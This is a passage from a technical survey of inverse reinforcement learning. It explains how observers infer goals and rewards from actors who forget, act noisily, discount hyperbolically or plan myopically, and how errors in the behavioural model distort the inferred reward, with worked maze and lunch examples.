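Their simulated actor starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which arm of the T contains the reward. At every step, each memory of having seen the object has some probability of disappearing. The actor then chooses nearly optimally, given what it still remembers and how quickly it forgets:

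| Chance of losing a memory at each step | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0% | Looks once and goes straight to the correct arm |
| 40% | Looks at the object several times before leaving |
| 70% | Leaves, forgets, and goes back to check |
| 100% | Guesses an arm without looking |

If the actor has a 40 per cent chance of forgetting at each step, a memory lasts three steps only about 22 per cent of the time, so it helps the actor to look at the clue repeatedly. An observer who assumes perfect memory would have to explain the repeated looks as noise or a liking for the room. If the chance of forgetting is 100 per cent, the same observer might conclude that the actor doesn't care about the reward, because it never looks for the clue.

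Zhu and colleagues' observer is given the goal and estimates the actor's rate of forgetting together with its current memories. It keeps many guesses about both and gives more weight to those that predict the next action well. Its average error fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps. Early on, it can confuse rates that lead to similar actions. When the true rate was 40 per cent, for example, it at first also treated 60 per cent as plausible.

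They then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the actor of the object, or suggest a move, which carried a larger penalty than a reminder. It rarely interrupted actors with good memories, gave reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and mostly suggested moves to those who would forget a reminder at once.

All these actors were simulated, and they forgot exactly as the observer assumed. The observer also knew the layout and rules of the maze, and its list of possible rates always included the true one. The results show that the method can find the right setting of a correct model, but not how well it would work on a person who confuses two objects instead of forgetting one.

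### Telling a false belief from an odd goal

The most accessible evidence of an actor's beliefs is often what the actor has had a chance to see. Tauber and Steyvers (2011), in *Using Inverse Planning and Theory of Mind for Social Goal Inference*, imagine a man who runs towards a bank just after four robbers have entered it. He may want to stop the robbery, or he may want to cash a paycheck before closing time. Knowing whether he saw the robbers go in would help an observer infer which.

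In their experiment, 28 students watched 128 animations of two triangles in a maze. They knew that one triangle was a cop and the other a robber, and had to say which of the two the moving triangle was. When the moving triangle looked at the other through an open door and then moved towards it, most people answered "cop". When a closed door blocked its view, the same movement left them uncertain. A model that took account of both gaze and doors predicted every participant's answers better than three alternatives did. The worst of the three was a model in which the moving triangle knew where everything was.

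Participants were told that the triangles knew only what they could see, and the story set what cops and robbers want. In ordinary life, a clear view is good evidence that someone knows a fact, unless they weren't paying attention. But people also learn things from messages, habit and other people, so a blocked view is weaker evidence that someone doesn't know.

Actors who look for information also reveal something about their beliefs. In the food-truck experiments, observers could infer little about how a student ranked the other two trucks, or what he thought was behind the building, if he went straight to the nearest truck. They could infer much more about both if he walked round the building to check and then turned back.

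Behaviour across several situations can also help. Baker and colleagues (2009) showed 23 people the paths of "aliens" through a maze. When paths from different starting points all made a detour through the same spot, people inferred that the alien meant to go there and expected it to do so again from a new starting point. The aliens had no false beliefs, but someone who wrongly thinks the direct road is closed may also take the same detour every day.

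The actor's behavior after learning the truth is therefore more useful evidence. In the noodle shop example, the man's walk to a shop he thought was open made noodles four times as probable as a stroll. Suppose he then finds a notice that the shop has closed for good. If he wants noodles, he is now a quarter as likely to take this route as a man out for a stroll. A second walk makes the odds even, and a third makes a stroll four times as probable. This inference works only if he read the notice and remembers it, because a forgetful man who still wants noodles would also keep coming back.

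An observer can also ask actors what they believe, but people can't report an error they don't know they are making. When playing without assistance, the lunar lander players gave an average rating of 4.58 out of 7, slightly above neutral, to the statement that they intuitively understood the game's physics, but only 1.17 to the statement that they didn't crash. A question about a specific belief may reveal more than one about general understanding. Pollack's mail user would probably claim to understand file permissions, but might expose the mistake if asked whether permissions apply to the system manager.

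## Mistakes, noise and systematic bias in the actor's choices

A man can know that the noodle shop has closed for good and still walk there on Monday out of habit. An observer who is right about his options and beliefs still can't explain the walk, because the man chose badly. The observer needs a behavioural model that allows for bad choices, and that model determines how strongly each bad choice counts as evidence against the man's real goal.

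### Three ways to treat a bad move

For an actor who always chooses perfectly, the value of a state satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′))]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The sum is the action's long-run value, Q(s, a), which is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of what follows. Reddy and colleagues' model also uses Q(s, a). Taking the maximum selects the best action. V appears on both sides because the value of a state depends on the states that follow it. A program can solve the equation by value iteration, which starts with a guess and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

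Under perfect optimality, any action with less than the highest Q has probability zero, so one wrong turn on the way to the noodle shop rules out noodles as the man's goal. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, he takes the wrong turn 11.9 per cent of the time if its Q is 2 lower than the right turn's.

The third model, maximum causal entropy, is the most popular basis for inverse reinforcement learning, according to Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The actor maximizes total reward plus a bonus for randomizing between actions. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the maximum in the Bellman equation becomes

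V(s) = ln[sum over actions a of exp(Q(s, a))]

and the actor chooses action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). This resembles the Boltzmann formula, but a state is now worth more if there are several good ways to continue from it. Suppose the right street has one way on to the shop, and the wrong one leads to a square with four equally good ways on. The probability of the wrong turn rises to 35.1 per cent.

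Suppose the observer at first thinks noodles and a stroll equally probable, and a man out for a stroll takes either street half the time:

| Behavioural model | Chance of the wrong turn if he wants noodles | Posterior for noodles after it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | 0% | 0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 11.9% | 19.3% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 35.1% | 41.3% |

Gleave and Toyer justify the third model as a cautious choice. It is the most random way of behaving that matches the average features of the demonstrations, which minimizes the observer's expected loss if an adversary picks the actor's true behaviour. "Causal" means that the bonus at each step depends only on what the actor knows by then. Without this restriction, the model would give more probability to actions with unpredictable results, and the actor would seem to like risk.

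### Errors that repeat

In all three models, once the observer knows the state and the reward function, an actor's past choices don't help predict the next one. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the shortest, but the person takes A four days in a row. An observer who is certain that the person wants a short walk still predicts B on the fifth day.

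An observer who is unsure of the reward makes a different mistake, which is to treat repeated habit as new evidence. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely: B is better for this person by 2, or A is better by 2, perhaps because of the view. With β at 1, each walk along A multiplies the odds that A is better by exp(2), or 7.4, so four walks bring them to 2,981 to 1. But if the person chose A once and then kept to it out of habit, the last three walks add no evidence, and the odds should stay at 7.4 to 1. Lowering β doesn't solve the problem, because it models the person's choices as more random, and someone who chose at random among three routes would take A four times running only once in 81 tries.

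Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the Boltzmann formula to whole policies. In their model, a person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one but follows it consistently, so the observer learns the person's habits as it watches. In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, this model predicted real players' actions far better than the usual one did, and about as accurately as a model trained on much more human data. The researchers gave the observer the reward function, so the experiment is evidence about predicting people, and only indirectly about inferring what they want.

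### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Habit is one of many repeated errors. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, construct others by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time:

| Part changed | Bias | How the simulated actor plans |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Usually picks better actions |
| Probabilities P | Illusion of control | Treats chance events as more predictable than they are |
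| Probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward r | Prospect bias | Feels large gains and losses less than in proportion, and weighs losses differently from gains |
| Sum of reward and future value | Extremal | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Discounting | Myopia or hyperbolic discounting | Ignores or underweights later rewards |

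Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength. For example, one form of myopia limits value iteration to h rounds, so the actor ignores anything more than h steps away.

Chan and colleagues simulated the actors because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, and inferring it would require the assumptions they wanted to test. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed an exact posterior. They scored this posterior by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function. An observer that learns nothing and spreads its probability evenly scores 4.16. One that is confidently wrong and gives the true function a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9, which is worse.

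When the observer treated biased actors as Boltzmann-rational with β at 10, its log loss could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The increase in loss from using the wrong model was also much larger than the differences in loss between biases when the observer had the right model.

A small grid example shows how this happens. The actor crosses ice to reach one of two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4 points. One move in five slips sideways, and falling into a hole takes away 10 points. A myopic actor who looks at most four steps ahead heads for the near reward because the other lies beyond that distance. A Boltzmann observer assumes that the actor weighed both rewards, and concludes that the far one can't be worth much more than the near one.

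If the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4, a Boltzmann-rational actor with β at 10 would choose the near reward about once in 10 trillion tries, ignoring slips and discounting. If both were worth 1, the actor would choose the near reward half the time. One walk to the near reward therefore convinces the observer, at odds of about 5 trillion to 1, that the far reward is worth 1 and not 4. An observer who knew about the myopia would learn nothing about the far reward from this walk.

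The second finding surprised Chan and colleagues. When the observer knew the exact bias, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which 30 steps of behaviour revealed more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did (p < 0.001). The same can happen in the grid. Suppose the far reward is worth 4, and the observer wants to know whether the near one is worth 1 or 0. A rational actor walks round the hole to the far reward in both cases. An actor who looks five steps ahead goes to the near reward if it is worth 1, so the observer can learn the near reward's value from the actor's path.

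Noise can be informative for the same reason. Suppose an actor chooses between two actions, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward that is a positive whole number. A rational actor always takes the second, whatever its reward. With β at 1, a Boltzmann-rational actor takes it 73 per cent of the time if its reward is 1 and 88 per cent if its reward is 2, so an observer who sees enough choices can work out the reward. This only works if the observer knows β, which sets the scale of the rewards.

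In a driving simulation, the observer had to infer which of four weights a driver gave to keeping up speed. The observer learned almost nothing from a driver who planned seven steps ahead, because that driver merged between two cars under all four weights. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead gave the observer more information by leaving the road to overtake when the weight was large enough, though such driving would be undesirable on a real road.

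An observer needs a precise model of an actor's bias to benefit from it, but a less precise model may be enough to avoid the worst errors. In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. An observer who confused a short planning horizon with steep discounting also did better than the one who assumed Boltzmann noise.

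### Temptation mistaken for preference

Evans and colleagues model people who make a plan and abandon it when temptation is close. Their actors discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + k × d, where k is the strength of the bias. A naive actor doesn't foresee how this will affect its later choices, while a sophisticated one does.

Suppose k is 1, and a diner values a doughnut at 6 immediately and −4 a step later, and a vegetarian meal at 2 immediately and 4 a step later. The meal is better in total, by 6 to 2. He starts three steps from the doughnut shop, and the café that serves the meal is two steps beyond it. At the start, the discounted value of the café is 0.90 and that of the doughnut is 0.70, so he heads for the café. When he reaches the door of the doughnut shop, the discounted values are 1.67 for the café and 4 for the doughnut, so he goes in. A Boltzmann observer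 with β at 1, considering only his real tastes and the same totals reversed, would give odds of 55 to 1 that he prefers doughnuts.

A sophisticated diner with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the shop. An observer who doesn't allow for temptation has to attribute the detour to noise or some other preference.

Evans and colleagues showed their program three trips by one diner, who ate doughnuts twice and took the long way to the café once. The program put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 59 per cent, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges agreed. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. The human figure has a margin of 7 points, so it doesn't establish that most people would side with the café, but it suggests that many don't judge preference just by counting visits.

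### Inferring a goal from a plan that fails

An actor can plan badly even when not tempted. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an actor who plans a limited distance ahead, carries out that part of the plan, and then plans again. The amount of planning varies at random, and the search favours positions that look close to the goal. Like Zhu and colleagues' observer, theirs keeps many weighted guesses. Each guess includes a goal and a partial plan, which the observer extends as new moves arrive.

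The new observer was tested in mazes with three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key opens one door and works only once. In one maze, the actor ignores two keys that it will need, spends its only key on the first door in front of the blue gem, and gets stuck. People can see that it wanted the blue gem. The new observer could too, because it allows for a planner that looks only a little way ahead, and such a planner might well make this mistake. A Boltzmann observer settled on the red gem, which took fewer steps to reach. An observer based on Ramírez and Geffner's method gave all three gems the same probability once the actor was stuck, because it assumes that the actor can always still reach its goal.

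Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the programs with eight people, who judged the actor's goal every six steps along ten paths, six of which involved backtracking or failure. The limited-planning observer's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, and the Boltzmann observer's at 0.51.

The pilot had only eight participants, but a follow-up had similar results. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added slips of action and confused goals to the model. In the mazes, the extended model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with the judgements of 18 people. In a second task, 27 people watched an actor stack lettered blocks to spell a word. When the blocks read "paer", people inferred that the actor meant "pear", while the Boltzmann observer gave a higher probability to "reap" because it was fewer moves away. For simple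 slips, such as a few false steps that the actor soon corrected, models with only random noise matched people's judgements slightly better than the full model did.

### Where a mistake ends and a preference begins

The prospect bias in Chan and colleagues' list shows why this boundary is hard to draw. Their biased actor replaces each reward r with a transformed reward f(r) and then plans perfectly. A rational actor whose true reward was f(r) would behave identically. So we can't tell from choices alone whether someone who gives up a lot to avoid losses is making a mistake or just hates losing.

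Temptation gives the observer more evidence of a mistake, because the diner's choice conflicts with his own plan. The sophisticated diner even walks farther to stop himself from choosing the doughnut, which is good evidence that he would consider that choice a mistake, at least when he sets out. He may feel differently at the door, so the observer still has to decide which judgement should count.

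People seem to want such evidence before they explain a choice by temptation. When Evans and colleagues' participants had already seen a diner choose the café twice, they rated temptation as the best explanation for his choosing a doughnut. Other participants, who knew nothing about the diner, more often suggested that he didn't know about a closer shop or preferred the one he went to.

Judgements about questions of fact can be checked against something other than the actor's own choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use the example of Linda, a former student activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues keep the Boltzmann formula but lower β for any judgement that a language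 model rates as biased, so that it counts for less. This suits questions with a right answer, but if it were applied to tastes, the language model's ratings would determine whose preferences to discount.

The same ambiguity affects observers of AI systems. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies language models in games where private gain conflicts with the common good. A model that takes too much from a shared pool may be selfish, or may not have looked beyond the current round. The paper estimates preferences together with short-sightedness, a tendency to repeat choices, and random lapses. This method predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning, but that doesn't prove it separated preferences from mistakes correctly.

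### The case for a simple noisy model

One argument for keeping the noise model is that it makes the calculations manageable. Methods based on maximum causal entropy have learned rewards in simulated robot-control tasks with many dimensions, while Chan and colleagues' exact comparisons needed very small worlds. But a more realistic model isn't always slower. In the gem mazes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer averaged 0.86 seconds per step, while a standard Boltzmann observer, which had to estimate values across the whole maze in advance, averaged 154 seconds.

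A simple model of the actor's mistakes also supports clear guarantees. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an actor that is still learning and whose average regret shrinks towards zero. An observer who knows only this can infer the actor's favourite action in each state, but nothing general about how it ranks the others. If the actor is Boltzmann-rational, its occasional inferior choices reveal that ranking, and the paper can bound the error in the inferred rewards.

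Small errors in the noise level do limited harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the actor's β is 20 per cent below the assumed value, the observer infers the true rewards multiplied by 0.8, with their order unchanged. The resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a 10 per cent error causes about a quarter of the loss that a 20 per cent error does. More demonstrations don't remove this loss. The result applies to actors whose behaviour fits some reward function close to the true one, so it doesn't cover the myopic actor.

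Even a detailed model of the actor can be wrong. When simulated actors planned as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer assumed, it ranked the right word first in 87 per cent of block-stacking problems by the time the actor was three-quarters of the way through. This fell to 43 per cent when the actors used a cruder rule to judge their distance from the goal, partly because their behaviour was more erratic. With five real people, whose way of planning nobody knew, it was 73 per cent.

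An observer who models temptation can misjudge someone who really does love doughnuts. If the observer expects a tempted café-lover to stop at the doughnut shop every time he passes, it can't tell him from a doughnut-lover even after a hundred visits, so its conclusion depends on its prior. An assistant that initially believed the customer preferred the café would keep steering him away from a shop he was happy with. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) explores learning biases from data instead of specifying them in advance.

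An observer who keeps the simple model can reduce overconfidence by assuming a lot of noise. In the grid example, lowering β from 10 to 1 cuts the odds for the wrong reward from 5 trillion to 1 to about 10.5 to 1. But the myopic actor will make the same choice again, and after three such walks the odds exceed 1,000 to 1.

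## How much a small modelling error can distort the inferred reward

Chan and colleagues' myopic actor behaved very differently from the Boltzmann-rational one that their observer assumed. A designer who knew about the myopia would use a better behavioural model, though still not a perfect one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say that misspecification may be manageable if a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function, but practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward.

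To state the question exactly, let f be the observer's behavioural model, a function that turns a reward function R into a policy f(R). The actor has a true reward function R* but behaves according to a different function, g. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function R̂ that satisfies

f(R̂) = g(R*)

When f and g are close, whether R̂ is close to R* depends on how one measures closeness between policies and between reward functions.

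### When two reward functions count as equivalent

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker standard requires only that they have the same optimal policies, while the stronger requires that they rank all policies in the same order. The weaker standard is enough for an assistant that can find the best policy, but an assistant that has to compare imperfect policies needs the stronger one.

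They prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path, these additions cancel out except for an amount fixed by the starting state.
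- Redistribution changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same.

Shaping depends on the discount factor γ, and redistribution depends on the probability of each outcome. An observer who is wrong about either will therefore treat some reward functions as equivalent when they are not.

### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate call an assumed model f robust to the true model g if R₁ and R₂ are equivalent whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂). They also require that the inferred reward be equivalent to the true one when f is correct, and that f can produce every policy that g produces.

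The optimality model isn't robust to any error. Suppose the observer assumes that the actor takes every optimal action and no others. Under that assumption, two reward functions predict the same policy only if they have the same optimal policies. If the actor's policy differs from the one the model predicts for his true reward function, but the model can still explain it, the observer will infer a reward function with different optimal policies. For example, if a man prefers noodles but eats at the café out of habit, the observer will conclude that he prefers the café. Under the stronger standard, the model fails even when it is correct, because optimal actions don't reveal how the actor ranks the other actions.

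A Boltzmann-rational actor's choices contain more information than the observer needs to identify the best action, so the observer can still identify it when the model is somewhat wrong. It is enough that the actor takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. Suppose noodles are worth 3 to the man, the café 2 and a sandwich 0, and he chooses noodles 90 per cent of the time and each alternative 5 per cent. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that noodles are better than either alternative by ln(18), or about 2.9. The true differences are 1 and 3, but the observer still ranks noodles first. If the noodle shop closes, however, the observer has no reason to take him to the café instead of the sandwich stall.

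Under the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β, which just rescales the inferred rewards. Maximum causal entropy is likewise robust only to a wrong weight on randomness. These results assume unlimited data. An observer that sees only a few choices and assumes too high a β will still be overconfident.

Under either standard, none of the three models is robust to any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. But two reward functions are either equivalent or not, so this result doesn't show whether the inferred reward function is slightly wrong or disastrously wrong. Skalse and Abate expected at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to similar optimal policies, and left the question for later work.

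### Measuring the distance between reward functions

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces equivalence between reward functions with a distance. Euclidean distance is unsuitable because it doesn't reflect how reward functions rank policies. Multiplying a reward function by 100 can move it far from the original without changing how it ranks any policies. A reward function with tiny values is close to its own negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

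The STARC distance measures how much two reward functions differ. To calculate it, one takes all the reward functions that differ from the first only by shaping and redistribution, picks the smallest, and scales it to length 1. One then does the same for the second reward function and halves the Euclidean distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two rank policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. A reward function that makes all policies equally good is at a distance of 0.5 from any that doesn't, so an error of 0.5 is as large as concluding that the actor has no preferences.

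With this measure, Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for the error to stay within a limit ε under the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. The actor must always behave exactly as the model predicts for some reward function within ε of the true one. An actor can behave almost as the model predicts and still not meet this condition.

They prove that if a model is continuous, meaning that small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, no limit on the behavioural error can guarantee a STARC error below 1. This is because some actors are nearly indifferent. With β at 1, a man who values noodles 0.01 more than the café chooses them 50.25 per cent of the time, and one with the opposite preference chooses them 49.75 per cent of the time. A tiny error in the model can make an observer confuse the two. Excluding small reward functions doesn't help, because a large one can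 combine a tiny preference with a large amount of shaping, which doesn't affect choices.

The observer has the man's preference backwards, but this error is less serious than it looks because the man would lose only 0.01 by eating at the wrong place. The STARC distance doesn't reflect how small this loss is, since it scales every reward function to the same length.

### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

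A wrong discount factor can reverse a clear preference. Suppose the man can eat at the café now, which is worth 1, or walk on and eat noodles one step later. The walk is worth 0 and the noodles are worth 2, so with his discount factor of 0.90, walking on is worth 1.80. With β at 1, he walks on 69 per cent of the time.

The observer knows β and the value of the café, but assumes a discount factor of 0.91. To explain his choices, it needs rewards for which walk + 0.91 × noodles = 1.80. Many pairs fit, and since he has no further choice once he sets off, his behaviour can't show which is right:

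| Reward function | Walk | Noodles | Value of walking on at 0.91 | Value at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.80 |
| Inferred, moderate | 0 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| Inferred, extreme | −91.02 | 102 | 1.80 | 0.78 |

At his real discount factor, the extreme reward function makes the café the better choice by 0.22, although he actually prefers noodles by 0.80.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions affect what happens next, an observer who assumes an even slightly wrong discount factor for the actor has no guarantee of a STARC error below 0.5. The theorem covers every behavioural model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, including all three standard ones. The true discount factor is hard to establish because published estimates for people vary widely.

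They prove the same for transition probabilities, with an example on a grid whose opposite edges join up. The actor likes moving right and always moves as intended. The observer thinks that moves slip, so an attempt to go right is equally likely to lead straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function that fits the actor's behaviour gives 1 for any move to the right. Another gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for either diagonal, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. If moves slipped, an attempt to go right would earn an average of 1 under both. Because moves don't slip, the second reward function favours going left.

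The smaller the modelling error, the more extreme the misleading reward function has to be. If the observer thinks only one move in 100 slips, the diagonals must be worth 199 instead of 2. If the observer in the lunch example knew that every reward lay between −5 and 5, their estimate of the value of walking on could be off by at most 0.05. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyse the worst case, where one badly matched pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. They suggest that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of the negative results.

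### An adversarial actor and a linear bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a negative result but reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their observer knows the form of the reward function but not its parameters, θ, and chooses the values that make the observed behaviour most probable. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred parameters θ̂ and the true ones θ*, and the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the actor's policy π* and the assumed policy π̂.

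The negative theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any ε above zero, there is an actor for whom those actions are the most likely ones and

D(π* ‖ π̂) < ε in every state and for every θ, but ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² > ½ × (largest possible ‖θ − θ′‖²)

The model can be almost perfect everywhere while the inferred parameters are wrong by a large part of their possible range. The factor of ½ is slightly too strong, because with one parameter and θ̂ in the middle of its range, the squared error can't exceed a quarter of the squared range. The construction still supports a factor of about a quarter, so the conclusion barely changes.

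In an example from Hong and colleagues, an actor picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring high numbers if θ is high and low numbers if θ is low. The observer sees one choice, the number 1, and infers a θ near 1. The actor's θ is actually near 0, but the actor greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, this bias hardly changes the policy as a whole. They consider such a case unlikely, because the bias has to coincide with exactly the actions that the observer happens to see.

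Their positive theorem assumes that both policies are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c, where c is above zero. Then

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of D(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̂(· | s; θ*)) over the states s that the actor visits

So halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

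Suppose the man prefers noodles to the café by an amount θ, whose true value is 1. A Boltzmann model with β at 1 predicts that he will choose noodles 73.1 per cent of the time, but he chooses them 70 per cent of the time, a divergence of 0.0024. If θ must lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.09, so θ̂ should be within 0.23 of the true value. The observer infers 0.85, an error of 0.15. If θ could be anywhere between −5 and 5, c would fall below 0.01 and the limit on the error would rise to about 0.9. A small error in the model has a greater effect when choices are nearly certain, because such choices reveal little about the strength of a preference.

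Log-concavity roughly requires that if raising θ makes an action less attractive, raising it further doesn't make the action attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

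They also bound the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor γ̂:

average D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̂ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̂) × (1 − γ*)]

The bound on the divergence is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but the multiplier can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. These numbers resemble those in the grid experiments, where the squared error in θ can't exceed 9, so the resulting bound on that error is uninformative there unless c is above 111. A similar bound for wrong transition probabilities has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so it also becomes very large when the discount factor γ is close to 1. The experiments therefore provide better evidence than the bounds do that realistic errors cause limited harm.

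### Lava, landers and ten people

The first experiments used three grids of 8 by 4 squares. The actor could reach a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava, and 30 per cent of moves went in an unintended direction. The observer knew everything except the goal's value, for which it considered 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. One kind of simulated actor underestimated the chance of an unintended move and so took risky routes to the goal. Another discounted the future too steeply and so favoured the waypoint. For both, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred value, and the error rose less than proportionally with the divergence.

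Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, where the unknown was the landing pad's horizontal position, which had 32 possible values. The simulated pilots either misjudged the effect of their thrusters or had not finished learning to fly. Each condition was repeated ten times, with a sample of 10,000 observations each time.

They then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated its policy as the true human policy. As they gradually changed the observer's model from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation, the error in the inferred position fell.

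The human experiment is a fairly easy test because the observer's model moved in a straight line towards the right answer, while a real designer might fix one bias and introduce another. The observer also had only one number to infer in all these experiments.

### Why the results are compatible

Most of the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's negative results disappears when there is only one unknown. If the observer in the lunch example knows that the walk is worth 0, they can only infer that noodles are worth 1.98, which is wrong by 0.02. The reversal is possible only if the walk's value is also unknown and can be very large. Hong and colleagues assume that a single set of parameters fits best, and treat ambiguity as a separate issue. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. It always fails when rewards are unrestricted, because even unlimited data from one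 environment identify a reward function only up to potential shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains.

The groups also measure reward error differently. If the man prefers noodles by 0.01 and the observer infers a preference for the café by 0.01, the squared error is only 0.0004, but the STARC distance is 1. Hong and colleagues chose squared error because they wanted to allow for any future environment, and some environments can magnify even a tiny disagreement between reward functions. A small squared error therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a new setting.

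Finally, Hong and colleagues' bound is an average over the states that one actor visits, given that actor's true reward function, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function. Hong and colleagues also find no such guarantee in the worst case, as their negative theorem shows.

### A model known only to predict well

Hong and colleagues' bound uses the divergence between the actor's behaviour and the model's predictions for the true reward function, θ*. A practitioner who fits a reward function and then checks the model against new behaviour tests only its predictions for the inferred one, θ̂. These can be accurate because an error in the reward function has compensated for an error in the model, so their accuracy doesn't show that the divergence in the bound is small. In the lunch example, the extreme reward function predicts the man's choices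 perfectly.

This practitioner is in the position Skalse and Abate start from, f(R̂) = g(R*), so their warning applies. A good fit is also weak evidence for the behavioural model, because the Boltzmann model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability if the reward function is flexible enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong behavioural model still implies a reward function, but that function may not be the actor's own.

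The more recent *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lies between the two positions. It starts from what the observer will do with the reward function, and chooses the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit the data. Most methods instead pick an arbitrary one that fits and treat it as true. The paper's method also reports the worst-case loss, and if this is too large, the observer needs more data. This protects against ambiguity but not against a wrong model. An observer who is sure that the discount factor is 0.91 would see no danger in the lunch example, because at that value both inferred reward functions favour noodles equally. The method can allow for some carelessness by the actor if it assumes only that the behaviour is within a stated margin of optimal.

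Another way to reduce ambiguity is to watch the actor in several environments. In the simulations in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an observer saw 100 demonstrations and then had to act in 1,000 new environments. Its worst loss was 0.244 if all the demonstrations came from one environment, and 0.126 if it could choose informative ones from a varied set. These demonstrators behaved exactly as the observer assumed. If demonstrators don't, but their behaviour still fits a nearby reward function, the observer's extra loss is at most proportional to what they lose by their mistakes. Hong and colleagues don't provide a bound on performance like this one. The requirement that behaviour fit a nearby reward function is essentially Skalse and Abate's exact condition.

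*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies how an observer learns rewards from people's comparisons of pairs of outcomes when its estimate of the hidden state is wrong by a fixed amount. In the paper's simulations, larger errors in this estimate generally led to larger errors in the reward parameters, and more comparisons didn't remove the reward errors. These errors mostly grew gradually, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments, but both studies took the form of the reward function as known.

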